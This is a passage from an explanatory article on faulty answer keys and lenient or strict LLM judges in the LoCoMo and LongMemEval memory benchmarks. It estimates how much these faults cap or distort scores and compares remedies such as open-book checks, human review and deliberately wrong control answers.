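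One definite error in 500 questions does not show that LongMemEval's answer key is far more accurate than LoCoMo's. Chanhnourack drew all eight cases from questions that Grok 4.6 had failed. If Grok had given the same wrong answer as the key, it would have been marked correct, and he would have had no reason to check the question. Chronos reports a fault in another question, which Chanhnourack has not classified.

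### The highest score a correct system can expect

If 99 of 1,540 keys are wrong and a system answers every question correctly, it matches the key on the other 1,441. That gives

$$\frac{1540 - 99}{1540} = \frac{1441}{1540} \approx 93.6\%.$$

The judge can lower this further. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, $r$ is again the share of correct answers that the judge rejects when the key is right, and $a_k$ is the share it accepts when the key is wrong, a perfect system can expect

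$$s_{\max} = (1-e)(1-r) + e\,a_k.$$

In Yu and colleagues' audit, the judge rejected about 8% of the correct answers from the larger version of LazyMem. With $e = 6.4\%$, $r = 8\%$ and $a_k = 0$, the expected maximum is about 86%. This estimate is probably slightly low, since faulty keys may have caused some of those rejections.

Scores can exceed the 93.6% limit because a lenient judge may accept a correct answer that differs from the key. A system that scores 95% has 1,463 answers marked correct, at least 22 of them on questions that Penfield Labs lists as faulty. The judge may have been lenient on those questions, or the system may have made the same mistakes as the key. Developers who adjust a system to score higher on LoCoMo could therefore be training it to miscalculate dates.

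### When a lead is too small to matter

The 99 faulty questions in LoCoMo could account for an entire lead of 6.4 points if the leading system were marked correct on all of them and the other system on none. Researchers can check how much of a lead depends on these questions by removing them, since they are listed, and comparing the systems on the remaining 1,441.

Chance also affects which system leads, even with a perfect key. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number that only one system answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the other does. By a common approximation, the lead is within the range of chance at the 95% level if

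$$|b - c| < 1.96\sqrt{b + c}.$$

In Chanhnourack's results, GPT-6.1 Sol answered the questions twice, once from up to ten sessions found by an ordinary search and once from Archivist's full material, which adds sessions, an index for some questions and further instructions.

| Comparison on LongMemEval | Scores | $b$ and $c$ | Lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol, both with Archivist | 479 and 474 | 15 and 10 | 5 | 10 |
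| GPT-6.1 Sol with Archivist and with ordinary search | 474 and 454 | 23 and 3 | 20 | 10 |

When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, GPT-6.1 Sol overtook Claude Opus by 471 to 469. The reversal came from the 30 questions whose information was missing from the history. On the other 470, Claude Opus led by four under both judges. Archivist's material also beat ordinary search under both judges, by 20 questions with one and 17 with the other. However, Chanhnourack had developed Archivist on these 500 questions, so a new set might give a smaller advantage.

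The calculation requires the mark for every question, not just the total. Chanhnourack found no question-by-question marks for Chronos, so he could not use the calculation to test his one-question lead.

A statistically significant lead can still come from a fault in the scoring. In an earlier test on LoCoMo, Chanhnourack measured how many words each reply shared with the answer key. Archivist's material raised this score by 2.0 points, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.5. When he scored only the line that contained the final answer, the gain disappeared.

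### What each remedy misses

Spencer tested whether each question was answerable by giving a language model the complete set of conversations and emails. The usual judge marked the model's answers, and Spencer discarded the questions the model failed. It passed 215 of 220. In the other five, the only evidence was something another person had written, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to treat it as fact. That caution is sensible in an assistant, so these failures reflect a disagreement about what the answer key should reward.

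The same check would probably have exposed John's degree and the Ferrari. It would miss a wrong date if the model's answer contained the same error as the answer key, and it would miss almost any fault if the judge accepted vague answers. It can also discard a sound question that the model was too weak to answer. People can check the questions instead, as HorizonBench's annotators did for a sample.

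Spencer left it to future work to search for facts that the writer added. That search would catch Nadia's invented childhood in Bristol. John's certificate is a harder case, because a script that didn't mention his degree would neither support nor contradict it. The search would have to flag every new fact and let someone decide which to keep.

| Remedy | Faults it can find | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
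| Open-book check | Keys that the history contradicts or doesn't support | Mistakes shared by the model and the key; inventions that don't affect an answer |
| Search for added facts | Inventions in the conversation | Errors of arithmetic in the key, such as "15 weeks"; errors by the judge |
| Human review | All of these in principle | Whatever the reviewers overlook or don't examine |
| Second judge | Marks that depend on one model's habits | Faulty keys, because both judges receive the same one |
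| Deliberately wrong answers | A judge that is too lenient | Correct answers that the judge rejects |

Human review is the most flexible remedy, but it takes a lot of labor. Yu and colleagues' three annotators each checked 5,068 marks across LoCoMo and LongMemEval. They could see the judge's decisions, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. Chanhnourack, who had no independent reviewer, first counted the workshop question as a definite error because he thought the $500 fee appeared nowhere in the evidence. He corrected this after finding that the user had stated the fee in sessions he had already published.

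Reviewing only failed answers also gives a one-sided picture of grading errors. Jonelagadda and colleagues examined answers that the judge had marked wrong and concluded that a better key would raise their score. They did not check the answers it accepted, some of which might not have deserved their marks.

Deliberately wrong answers are a useful test of a judge only if they are hard enough to recognize as wrong. In Chanhnourack's September test of the judge's instructions, GPT-4o graded all 288 control answers correctly, even though its verdict on one real answer had changed since the beginning of the month. Penfield Labs' vague answers are a harder test. Benchmark makers could also add correct answers in unusual wording to check whether the judge wrongly rejects them.

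Publishing every answer and its mark lets other people correct a score later, though it prevents none of these faults. Chanhnourack published both, so a reader who accepts that 81 days is not 15 weeks can raise his two results from 479 and 475 to 480 and 476 without rerunning the system.
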